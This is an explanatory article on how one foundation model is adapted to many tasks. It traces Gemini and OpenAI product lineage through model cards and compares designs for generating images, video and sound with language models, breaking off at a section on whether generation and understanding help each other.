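# How one foundation model comes to do many kinds of task

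## What a foundation model is and which products share one

A foundation model is a machine-learning model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in 2021 to mark a change in how the field worked. Before this change, an engineer who wanted a translator, a spam filter and an image captioner usually built three systems and trained each on its own data. With a foundation model, a company pays for one very large training run on text, computer code, images and sound, then does much less work to adapt the model to each use. Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models are examples.

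Developers have turned models of this kind into image generators, solvers of olympiad mathematics problems and agents. An agent is a model that repeatedly takes an action, such as clicking in a web browser, and receives the result before acting again. People often describe all of this as the work of one model. To judge whether they are right, we need to know what "one model" means and what the companies have disclosed about how their products are related.

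### How these models are trained

A language model operates on tokens. A token is an entry in a fixed list, usually a common word or a piece of a rarer one, and the list typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A small program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the list. Software can similarly cut an image into small square patches, or a recording into short slices, and turn each one into something the network can process alongside text. This lets a single network handle several kinds of data, called modalities.

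The network is nearly always a transformer, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017. It converts each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token is and adds in a mixture of their vectors, weighted by relevance. In the sentence "Anna thanked Maria because she had helped", attention carries information about the two women to the position of "she". The second part is a simpler network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

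A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine all these computations. A large model has hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them. Many recent models use a variant called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks and only a few of them run for any given token. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes such a design and explains that it lets the model's total capacity grow without a matching rise in computation per token. As a result, two tasks run on the same model can use partly different weights.

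Pretraining is the first and by far the broadest stage. The developer takes a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ from the training data and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The score for the whole sequence is the average loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is about 0.69. If it gave only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. After each batch of text the training program nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. This is why the data can be so broad. For Gemini 3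 Pro, Google DeepMind lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given an exam question, it may well produce four more questions instead of an answer, because exam papers list questions one after another.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use, and there are two main ways to do it. One is to train on examples. Staff or contractors (or another model) write good responses to a large set of requests, and the developer goes on training with the same loss as before, usually counting only the tokens of the response. The other way is to train by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. Here the model generates its own response $y$ to a request $x$, some procedure assigns a score $r(x,y)$, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many recipes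 maximise something like

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from the model as it was before this stage ($p_{\mathrm{ref}}$). Without it, a model trained hard for reward can start producing odd text that happens to score well. The reward can come from people's preferences between two answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is correct or whether a program passes its tests. A reward from an automatic check is called a verifiable reward. Google DeepMind reports using both examples and human preferences for Gemini 3 Pro, along with reinforcement learning that can draw on data from multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

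Training on examples makes a model's responses more like ones people have already written. Training by reward can take a model beyond what its trainers could have demonstrated, because it requires only a way to score the model's attempts, not an example answer.

Scaling, finally, means making the training run bigger: more parameters, more data and so more computation. A common rule of thumb puts the computation at about $6ND$ arithmetic operations for $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens. Developers scale because the loss falls in a predictable way when they do. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the curve

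$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

to several hundred training runs, with $\alpha$ about 0.34 and $\beta$ about 0.28 (a different $\beta$ from the one above). $E$ is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. With these exponents, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by about a fifth, and doubling the data cuts the third by a little less. So the returns diminish, but steadily. The loss is an average over all the training data, though. A lower figure does not show whether the model got better at arithmetic, at French or at both. People now also speak of scaling reinforcement learning, or of scaling test-time compute, which is the computation a model spends while it answers.

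### Four meanings of "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two products share a foundation model when they run on the same file of parameters (identical weights) and differ only in their instructions, tools or amount of computation. A chatbot and a document summariser can easily share a model in this sense, and any ability that training gave the model is then present in both.

More often, two products share a base model but differ in post-training. For example, the developer copies the weights, then trains one copy to control a browser and the other to write proofs. Both copies keep most of what they learned in pretraining. Skills that one copy gains after the split do not transfer to the other, but the developer can combine them by merging the copies or by training a later model on both kinds of data.

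Two networks can also share only an architecture. They have the same kinds of layers in the same arrangement, but each started from random weights and was trained separately. Saying that two products are "both transformers" describes only their architecture, and it is almost no evidence that they have abilities in common.

A single product can also use several models. From late 2023 until March 2025, when someone asked ChatGPT for a picture, the language model wrote a description and passed it to DALL·E 3, a separate image generator, though the user dealt with only one assistant.

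The distinction between these meanings matters because only the first two allow pretraining for one task to help with another. If a company's image generator and its mathematics model share just an architecture or an app, the range of tasks they cover together is weak evidence of what one foundation model can do.

### The Gemini family

Google is unusually explicit about which of its models derive from others. For each release, it publishes a model card, a short document on the model's inputs, outputs, training and tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* indexes these documents. Many of the recent cards have a line headed "Model dependencies", where Google names the model it derived the new one from.

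Google DeepMind states that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". The image generator released in the same month is built on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro as the base and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture and training data. The same holds for two smaller image models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) gives Gemini 3 Flash as the base, and its *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* gives Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

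Models for robotics and security can also share a foundation model. Gemini Robotics-ER 2 interprets scenes and plans steps for robots. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, which is reasoning about space, time and physical objects. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and its training included extra datasets of embodied reasoning tasks. According to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4*, Google also fine-tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash to find and patch software vulnerabilities, and sells the result as Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

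The browser agent is the most clearly documented case of one base with different post-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) gives the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base, including its architecture and training data, and lists only one addition, post-training to improve control of user interfaces.

The mathematics model's base is less clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) has no dependency line and describes the model only as "part of our Gemini 2.5 family". The additions it lists are new reinforcement learning techniques and access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems. It doesn't state that the model shares a base with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though that is the obvious guess. Three months later, the name "Deep Think" meant something different. Google DeepMind describes it as an optional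 setting for Gemini 3 Pro that improves problem-solving at the time of answering, which sounds like the same weights with more computation.

| Model | Output | Base that Google names | Addition that Google names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Text | None (new model) | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Images | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Images, text | Gemini 3 Flash | None |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | Text | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Embodied reasoning data |
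| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Browser actions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Post-training for interface control |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Text | Only "Gemini 2.5 family" | Reinforcement learning; mathematics solutions |

A product's name is a poor guide to which foundation model it is built on. Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, for example, is based on Gemini 3 Flash, despite the "3.1". So it would be rash to guess the parent of Nano Banana 2.1, an image model whose card is dated 6 October 2026, from its number, or to link it to Gemini 4 Argon because Argon's card is dated a week later. Google DeepMind lists both under "Gemini", but models in that group don't necessarily share a base model. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Argon as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence. There is good reason to think that the Gemini 4 generation has a new base, since Constellation Research quotes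 Google as saying it had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for that generation.

The cards also show that models in the same family can differ enough in capability for Google DeepMind to test them separately. For the browser agent, it relied on the ethics and safety evaluations it had already reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Deep Think, it ran its full set of tests for dangerous capabilities again because of "exceptional differences" from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models it had evaluated before. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Deep Think scored 60.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%.

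"Based on" also leaves open how Google made the image model. Gemini 3 Pro outputs only text and Gemini 3 Pro Image outputs pictures, so Google must have changed or added something, but it doesn't say what. It could have started from the raw base model or from the finished, post-trained one. It could also have attached a second network. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Gemini 3.1 Flash Image in this last way, as a transformer based on Gemini 3 Flash plus an "undisclosed rendering model". If that's correct, the Gemini part determines what the picture should contain and another component draws it. Google DeepMind doesn't mention a renderer in the card, which neither confirms nor rules out this description.

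The cards also leave out quantities. Google describes the Gemini 3 Pro card as fuller than earlier ones, but it doesn't give the parameter count, the number of training tokens, or any indication of how much of the training went to images or mathematics. Outsiders can learn from these cards which models are based on which, but not how much of a model's skill came from the earlier model and how much Google added later.

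Some products don't fit the idea of a single base. Google DeepMind lists Veo (video), Lyria (music) and Imagen (still images) under a separate heading, "Generative models". The website menu in Google DeepMind's *Gemini* also lists Veo, Lyria and Genie, which generates interactive worlds, under "Specialized models". It's hard to see why Google would keep these going if one foundation model could do everything well.

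The headings alone are weak evidence, because the same menu lists Gemini Robotics among the specialised models even though Gemini Robotics-ER 2 descends from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The dates in the index are stronger evidence. The Imagen 4 card dates from May 2025 and no newer Imagen has followed, while cards for Gemini-based image models have kept appearing, so Google seems to have moved its still-image work to the Gemini line. The same doesn't seem to have happened with music, since Lyria 3.5 arrived in July 2026 and no Gemini model in the index has obviously replaced it.

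Video is somewhere in between. Gemini Omni Flash takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. In the May 2026 version of its model card, *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that the model "combines Gemini's intelligence with our generative media models". This could mean that Google joined two networks together, or that it built one new network with the methods and data of both teams. The card calls it "a transformer-based model", in the singular, which slightly favours a single network. But Google names no parent model in that version, so its descent from a Gemini base is unproven.

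The claim that one Gemini base became an image generator, a mathematics solver and a browser agent is slightly oversimplified. In the 2.5 generation, the browser agent came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the mathematics model probably did too, but the image model shares a model card with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro fits the claim better. It is the stated base of an image generator, it has Deep Think as a setting, and Google DeepMind recommends it for agentic work, with no separate version for that purpose.

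### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's remarks on how one model descends from another are scattered across its product announcements and its system cards, which deal mostly with safety testing. The clearest concern GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024 (the "o" is for "omni"). In the system card, OpenAI said it had trained one network end to end on text, images and audio, and that this network processed all the inputs and outputs. When it switched on image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025, it described the feature as native to GPT-4o, in contrast to the separate DALL·E. OpenAI has therefore claimed that the two functions share a model, but they may not have used identical weights. It offered the image generator to developers under a separate name, gpt-image-1, which suggests at least a separately tuned version.

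Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, ran on a model called Computer-Using Agent, which OpenAI described as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. In May 2025 the company replaced that model with a version based on o3, one of its reasoning models, and referred to the older one as based on GPT-4o. The product kept its name through the change, so a product's name doesn't reliably identify the model it runs on.

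When OpenAI announced o1, the first of its o-series models, in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, but it did not name the base model. Outside analysts widely concluded that o1 has the same base as GPT-4o. They may well be right, but one of the clues, the two models' shared knowledge cutoff of October 2023, is weaker than it looks. A knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing, and a company can use the same collection of data for two separately trained models. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also share a cutoff, January 2025, yet Google has stated that Gemini 3 Pro does not derive from any earlier model.

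| Product | What OpenAI has stated | What is inferred or open |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation in GPT-4o | Native to GPT-4o | Whether the weights are identical to the chat model's |
| Operator, January 2025 | Based on GPT-4o, with reinforcement learning | How much came from each |
| Operator, May 2025 | Based on o3 | Whether o3 goes back to GPT-4o's base |
| o1 | Trained by reinforcement learning to reason | That its base is GPT-4o's |

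GPT-4o is the reverse of the Gemini 2.5 case. OpenAI has linked it to pictures and browsing, but the link to mathematical reasoning comes from outsiders.

Branding is not a reliable guide to which current products share a foundation model, because one name can cover several models. OpenAI described GPT-5, released in August 2025, as a system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chooses between them. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose language model and ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image generator. Finding both in the same app shows only that they share a product, as GPT-4 and DALL·E 3 once did. We would need a statement from OpenAI to conclude that ChatGPT Images 2.0 is built on GPT-6 Astra, as Gemini 3 Pro Image is on Gemini 3 Pro.

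## How a language model is made to produce images, video and sound

A language model's ordinary vocabulary has no tokens for the colour or brightness of a pixel, so to make the model produce images, a developer has to give it an output that software can turn into pixels. Researchers have published four main designs, which differ mostly in how much of the language model is used to generate the image.

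### Predicting an image token by token

The simplest idea is to make a picture look like text. The developer first trains a separate network, an image tokenizer, which has three parts. An encoder shrinks each patch of the image to a short vector $z$. A codebook holds a learned list of $K$ vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and the tokenizer finds the entry nearest to $z$:

$$k = \arg\min_{j} \lVert z - e_j \rVert^2 .$$

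For each patch of an image, the encoder keeps only $k$, the number of the closest vector in a codebook. A decoder then rebuilds the image from the vectors with those numbers. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder until the rebuilt images resemble the originals. After training, an image can be represented as a list of whole numbers, and a transformer can learn to predict the next number with the same loss it uses for words.

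An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, has 64 rows of 64 patches, which makes 4,096 tokens at one token per patch. If the tokenizer's codebook has 16,384 entries, each token carries 14 bits (because $2^{14} = 16{,}384$), so the whole image takes 57,344 bits, or about 7 kB. The raw pixels, at three bytes each, take 3.1 MB, so the tokenizer has made the image about 440 times smaller.

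The image loses mostly fine detail. The decoder uses neighbouring codes as well as each tile's own code, so it can produce more than 16,384 different tiles, but it still has to invent much of the detail. This works well for grass or hair, where any plausible blade or strand will do, but badly for small print or a distant face, where the viewer cares about the detail in the original.

Engineers measure the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}(255^2/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared error per colour value on a scale from 0 to 255. A higher ratio means less damage. *Twins* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) collected results for dozens of tokenizers on the same photographs. Those with a codebook mostly scored between 20 and 28, while many that keep the vectors as they are scored above 30. At the same 16-fold reduction in width and height, the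 codebook tokenizer of the LlamaGen model scored 20.65 and the codebook-free tokenizer of the video model Wan2.2 scored 31.25. These scores correspond to typical errors of about 24 and 7 brightness levels, respectively.

Meta's Chameleon is the standard example of this design. According to *MoMa* (2024), its tokenizer turns a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192, and those codes share a list of 65,536 tokens with the pieces of words. *Emu3* (2024) describes a model with finer patches, which needs 4,096 tokens for an image of that size and would need 16,384 for the image in the example above. Its developers kept the architecture of an ordinary language model and mainly enlarged the token list. They also halved the weight of image tokens in the loss, because so many of them would otherwise dominate training. When three people judged the results for each of 100 prompts,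 Emu3 scored level with DALL·E 3.

In this design, text and images share all the transformer's weights, and only the tokenizer is separate. Besides losing detail, the design makes image generation slow. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that Chameleon generates 1,024 tokens for a picture and about 30 for a caption. Chameleon also runs twice for every image token. A common reason for running a model twice is to compare its predictions with and without the prompt, and so strengthen the prompt's influence.

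Reading and drawing pictures also place conflicting demands on an encoder. A model can name a dog's breed from its general shape, but to draw the dog it also needs details such as individual hairs. *Janus* (2024) therefore argues that using one encoder for both jobs is a compromise. The model in *Janus-Pro* (2025) uses one encoder for images it reads and a codebook tokenizer for images it makes. Both feed the same transformer, which has a separate output layer for image tokens.

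### Removing noise inside the same transformer

Most image generators before these models used diffusion. During training, a program mixes random noise into a picture, and the network learns to tell the noise from the picture. To generate, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time. If $x_0$ is the original image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

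$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$, the step $t$ and a condition $c$ such as a caption, and its loss is the squared error of its guess at the noise:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\big].$$

Many newer models use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The program mixes image and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where $x_0$ is the image, $x_1$ is now the noise, and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the direction of that line, $v = x_1 - x_0$. To generate an image, the program starts from noise at $t = 1$ and takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction until it reaches $t = 0$.

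Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Transfusion*, trained a single transformer to do this and to predict text. The combined loss is just a weighted sum,

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{diff}},$$

where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the next-token loss on the text. They set $\lambda$ to 5 after preliminary trials. An autoencoder (an encoder and decoder with no codebook) compresses a 256 by 256 image, and the model receives it as 256 patches, each a vector covering 16 by 16 pixels. When the transformer outputs a marker for the start of an image, the program appends 256 patches of pure noise, runs 250 denoising steps and then goes back to writing text.

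Text tokens can attend only to what came before them, but Zhou and colleagues let the patches of one image attend to each other in both directions. In a model with 0.76 billion parameters and simple input layers, this improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 61.3 to 20.3. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

Transfusion also trained a series of models with Chameleon's recipe on the same data, which makes this one of the few fair comparisons between designs. At 7 billion parameters, the diffusion version reached an FID of 16.8 and the codebook version 29.6 (lower is better). The diffusion version matched the codebook version's FID with 1/34 of the training compute, and its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its caption, with about a third. The savings probably differ because the codebook loses more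 texture, which is important for FID, than content.

Images and text share nearly all the weights here too. In the simple version, the layers used only for images or only for text add less than 0.5% to the parameters. With the amount of text held equal, adding images lowered a small model's average accuracy on text benchmarks from 53.7% to 51.7%, and Chameleon's full recipe lowered it to 48.9%. The saving in training doesn't extend to generating images. Running 250 steps over 256 patches means computing 64,000 patches, while the codebook version of the same picture has 1,024 tokens. The patches within each step are computed in parallel, so the wait is shorter than if they were computed one at a time.

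### Attaching an image generator to a language model

An option that needs less training is to leave the language model unchanged and connect it to a separate diffusion network. The old ChatGPT did this crudely by sending DALL·E 3 a written description. Newer systems pass on the language model's internal vectors, which hold more information than a written description. *Can Unified Generation and Understanding Models Maintain Semantic Equivalence* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BLIP3-o as a language model that produces an intermediate vector representation and an attached diffusion model that draws the image from it. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that the generator in Alibaba's Qwen-Image receives the last layer's output from Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and images.

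Qwen-Image-2.0 keeps its predecessor's design. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2026) describes a frozen language model, Qwen3-VL, whose weights never change during training, and a diffusion transformer that learned to generate images over roughly 960,000 training steps. Because the two parts share no weights, the language model loses none of its skill with text, but it also gains nothing from the training on images.

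Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* that this design is quick to train and needs little data. They object that many such systems compress a whole conversation into a small, fixed number of vectors, so the generator never receives whatever doesn't fit. This is a fair criticism of those systems, but it applies less to Qwen-Image, which passes on the vectors for the user's full text.

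A connection can also carry the wrong kind of information. Vectors that describe what a photograph contains record its appearance poorly. In the figures Gong and colleagues collected, pictures rebuilt from BLIP3-o's representation have a PSNR of only 14.71, far below even those rebuilt from codebook tokenizers. This would be a serious problem for someone who wants to change a portrait's background but keep the face. The Qwen team avoids it by giving the generator the autoencoder's vectors, instead of the language model's, for any image the user supplies.

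The team also trained a faster copy of the generator that needs 4 denoising steps instead of 40. The results look comparable in the team's own side-by-side samples, so at least part of the heavy computation that diffusion requires during generation can be avoided.

### Separate weights with shared attention

Deng and colleagues at ByteDance wanted the two halves to be in contact all the way through. They took a language model, Qwen2.5, and copied all its trainable weights. In the resulting model, BAGEL, one copy processes text and the images that the model reads, while the other processes the image patches that it is drawing. At each layer, the vector $h_i$ at position $i$ goes through the weights for its own kind,

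$$q_i = W_Q^{m(i)} h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K^{m(i)} h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V^{m(i)} h_i,$$

where $m(i)$ is either "understanding" or "generation". The attention step then works on all the positions together. A patch that is halfway through denoising can therefore draw on every word of the prompt at every layer, with no narrow connection in between.

BAGEL has 14 billion parameters but uses only 7 billion for any one token, so it does the same amount of arithmetic as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model but takes up twice the memory. It also needs much more training than an attached generator. For each training image, it keeps up to three sets of vectors: a noisy set for learning to denoise, a clean set for later parts of the sequence to use, and a set from an encoder designed for understanding images.

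To test whether a second copy of the weights helps, Deng and colleagues trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same data. One shared all its weights, one duplicated only the part of each layer that processes each position separately, and one duplicated everything. Full duplication gave the lowest loss, with the clearest advantage on image generation. They infer that generation and understanding push the weights toward different values, at least at that size. If so, the two skills benefit from having some separate weights, even within one model.

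| Design | What text and images share | What is separate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens (Chameleon, Emu3) | The whole transformer | Image tokenizer | Fine detail; one step per token |
| Text and diffusion in one transformer (Transfusion) | Nearly the whole transformer | Autoencoder; small input and output layers | Many denoising steps; some text accuracy |
| Attached generator (BLIP3-o, Qwen-Image) | Only the vectors passed across | All the weights that draw | Whatever the connection leaves out |
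| Separate weights, shared attention (BAGEL) | Attention at every layer | A full set of weights for each | Double the memory; heavy training |

### What a language model adds to drawing

The gain in world knowledge is the easiest to see. The WISE benchmark has 1,000 prompts that require the model to work out what to draw. For example, a good picture of how an octopus behaves in danger needs a cloud of ink. FLUX.1-dev, a dedicated image generator, scores 0.50 out of 1. Including a language model in the system doesn't guarantee a better score, since Emu3 gets 0.39 and the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro gets 0.35. BAGEL scores 0.52 when it draws without first reasoning in text.

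BAGEL does much better if it plans first. When Deng and colleagues had it write out its reasoning and a fuller description before drawing, its WISE score rose to 0.70. Its score on a set of difficult image edits that they devised rose from 44.9 to 55.3. The network already had the knowledge, but the model used it much more reliably in its pictures after putting it into words.

The Qwen team's product handles this step with a separate language model, called a prompt enhancer. To train it, the team made detailed image descriptions short and vague, then had the model learn to restore the detail. A second round of training rewarded rewrites that led the image generator to produce better pictures. One of the team's sample prompts is a four-by-four sudoku with three empty cells. The puzzle has to be solved before the completed grid can be drawn, and a diffusion network isn't well suited to solving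 it.

Planning also helps a model follow instructions. GenEval tests whether a picture has the right objects in the right number, colour and position, and BAGEL's score on it rises from 0.82 to 0.88 when a language model rewrites the prompts. So a language model can make some of its contribution through ordinary text, without deep integration.

An image generator can't rely on its language model to spell the words that appear in a picture, because the model receives most words as one or two tokens, and a token's number doesn't show which letters are in it. Developers have therefore worked on lettering separately. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes an extra encoder that reads the prompt byte by byte. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes splitting any words in quotation marks into single characters, and states that the model then learns to write from less data. The Qwen team trained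 its autoencoder on documents, slides and posters so that small print would survive compression. Legible lettering seems to depend at least as much on this kind of targeted work as on a general command of language.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models can use what they know in text when they make images. They asked several openly available models 2,164 questions twice, once for a text answer and once for an image with the answer written in it. As a control, they also gave the models the correct answer and asked them only to draw it. Models that answered well in text did far worse when they had to draw the answer, and skill at the control task barely predicted which models would succeed. Poor lettering therefore can't be the whole explanation, and these models can fail to use knowledge in an image even when they can use it in text.

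### GPT-4o's record and the same faults in 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generation, it claimed in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that the feature could handle 10 to 20 different objects in a picture, while other systems struggled with five to eight. Yan, Ye and colleagues tested the feature within days in *GPT-ImgEval* (2025). The feature had no programming interface yet, so they wrote scripts that typed prompts into the ChatGPT website.

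GPT-4o had the top score on GenEval, 0.84, but this was only 0.01 ahead of an open model, HiDream-I1. On matching attributes to the right objects it scored 0.61, behind both HiDream-I1 and Janus-Pro. It led by more on WISE, where it scored 0.80 and no dedicated generator scored above 0.50, and on a test of edits that require reasoning, where it scored 0.929 and the best earlier method scored 0.572.

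Yan and colleagues also listed GPT-4o's faults. It cropped pictures, got proportions wrong and sometimes added a colour cast. It had trouble with complex scenes and non-English text, and its edits changed things the user wanted to keep. The researchers warn that the editing score tends to miss these unwanted changes. OpenAI admitted to several of the same problems, and The Express Tribune reported that the company's list included clipped posters, non-Latin scripts and very dense requests such as a full periodic table.

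Some of the same faults were still common in 2026. In May, the Qwen team wrote that current models distort or drop characters as the text in a picture gets longer, struggle with scripts other than English and Chinese, and leave out things that a complicated prompt asks for. The team presents Qwen-Image-2.0, which accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens, as a large improvement on all of these. Most of its evidence is sample images and people's preferences between models, which show that the pictures got better but not how often each fault still occurs.

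The team's way of fixing faults looks much more like adding abilities one at a time than waiting for a general ability to develop. An automatic system collects failures and sorts them by cause. If the model lacks some kind of knowledge, the team trains it on more data of that kind. If it has the knowledge but the prompt was poor, the team improves the prompt enhancer. For other failures, the team changes the rewards, which are separate for portraits, for following editing instructions and for leaving the rest of a picture alone.

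The evidence for the closed models is older. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with a picture. In one group of questions, the model sees, for example, three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers.

| Model | Task | Correct in text | Correct as a picture |
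|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Counting | 19% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Reasoning | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-Image-1 | Counting | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-Image-1 | Reasoning | 73% | 56% |

I would trust the Gemini rows more.

In their printed examples, Wang and colleagues took OpenAI's text answers from GPT-5 mini and its pictures from GPT-Image-1, so the OpenAI rows may compare two models rather than two abilities of one model. Both image models date from 2025, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 or Nano Banana 2.1 still has these faults.

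### Video and sound

A video is a sequence of images, so the same designs work for it. Emu3's tokenizer compresses time as well as space, so four frames at 512 by 512 pixels take 4,096 tokens, the same as one still image. The model then continues a clip as it would a sentence, by predicting the next token. Clip length is limited because Emu3 can handle only 131,072 tokens at once, enough for 128 frames, or about five seconds at 24 frames per second.

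Diffusion models denoise all the frames of a clip together. Mamoda2.5 uses one diffusion network to make and edit both images and video, and the contents of the input sequence determine which task it does. *Beyond Text Conditioning* (2026) compares ways to connect a language model to a video generator. Having the language model rewrite the prompt is simple, but the new prompt carries no fine visual information. The language model can instead pass a small set of learned vectors to the generator, but this set can become a bottleneck, much as it can with still images.

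For sound, the usual tokenizer is a neural audio codec. EnCodec, which Alexandre Défossez and colleagues at Meta published in 2022, cuts a recording into 75 slices per second. It encodes each slice with a series of codebooks, and each codebook after the first encodes the error left by the previous ones. With eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, a second of sound takes 600 tokens, or 6,000 bits, compared with 384,000 bits for the raw recording. A transformer can predict these tokens like any others, and diffusion also works on compressed sound.

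### Which design the closed models use

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, unlike DALL·E, which used diffusion. An autoregressive model produces its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. This description suggests that GPT-4o generates images as tokens, but a diffusion network could still turn those tokens into pixels at the end.

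Two pieces of evidence hint that GPT-4o has a diffusion decoder. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images made with a diffusion decoder from images made with an autoregressive one, and it labelled GPT-4o's images as diffusion. The classifier's only input is the finished image, so at best it identifies the last stage of generation. The other hint is a sample image in OpenAI's launch post, which shows a whiteboard diagram running from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. However, the diagram's text was part of the image prompt, and OpenAI never presented it as a description of GPT-4o.

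Google has disclosed less. It says in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it built Gemini to be "natively multimodal from the ground up" and that Omni will later produce images and audio as well as video, but it doesn't explain how the model generates any of them. If DeepLearning.AI is right that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image has a separate rendering model, that product would use an attached generator. OpenAI's statement covers only GPT-4o, so applying it to ChatGPT Images 2.0 would be a guess.

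## Whether making images and understanding them improve each other

A unified multimodal model, such as Chameleon, Transfusion or BAGEL, is a single network that both interprets and generates more than one kind of data, usually text and images. Many researchers hope that the two skills will improve each other. A network that can draw a bicycle must have learned where the chain goes, which might help it answer questions about photographs of bicycles. Practice answering such questions might also help it draw. Researchers call this mutual benefit synergy.

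One network could learn both to make images and to understand them without either skill helping the other. It might learn the two independently, or learning one might make it worse at the other because both use the same weights.

### The comparison that would show a benefit

Let $S_U(D_U)$ be the understanding score of a model trained only on understanding data $D_U$, and let $S_U(D_U, D_G)$ be the score of the same design trained on generation data $D_G$ as well. The benefit that understanding gets from generation is

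$$\Delta_{G \to U} = S_U(D_U, D_G) - S_U(D_U).$$

The benefit in the other direction is $\Delta_{U \to G} = S_G(D_U, D_G) - S_G(D_G)$, where $S_G$ is a score for generated images. Synergy means both differences are positive.

Ideally, the two models in each comparison would have the same starting weights, the same data for the task being tested and the same amount of computation. They can't quite match on all three, because training on the second task also takes computation. If the experimenters fix the total computation, the joint model trains less on each task, which alone could explain a loss. If they add the second task on top, the joint model trains for longer and sees more images, and either could explain a gain. One useful control is to train the understanding-only model on the same extra images with text exercises, such as writing descriptions, so that the main difference is whether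 the model had to generate images.

### How the architecture changes the result

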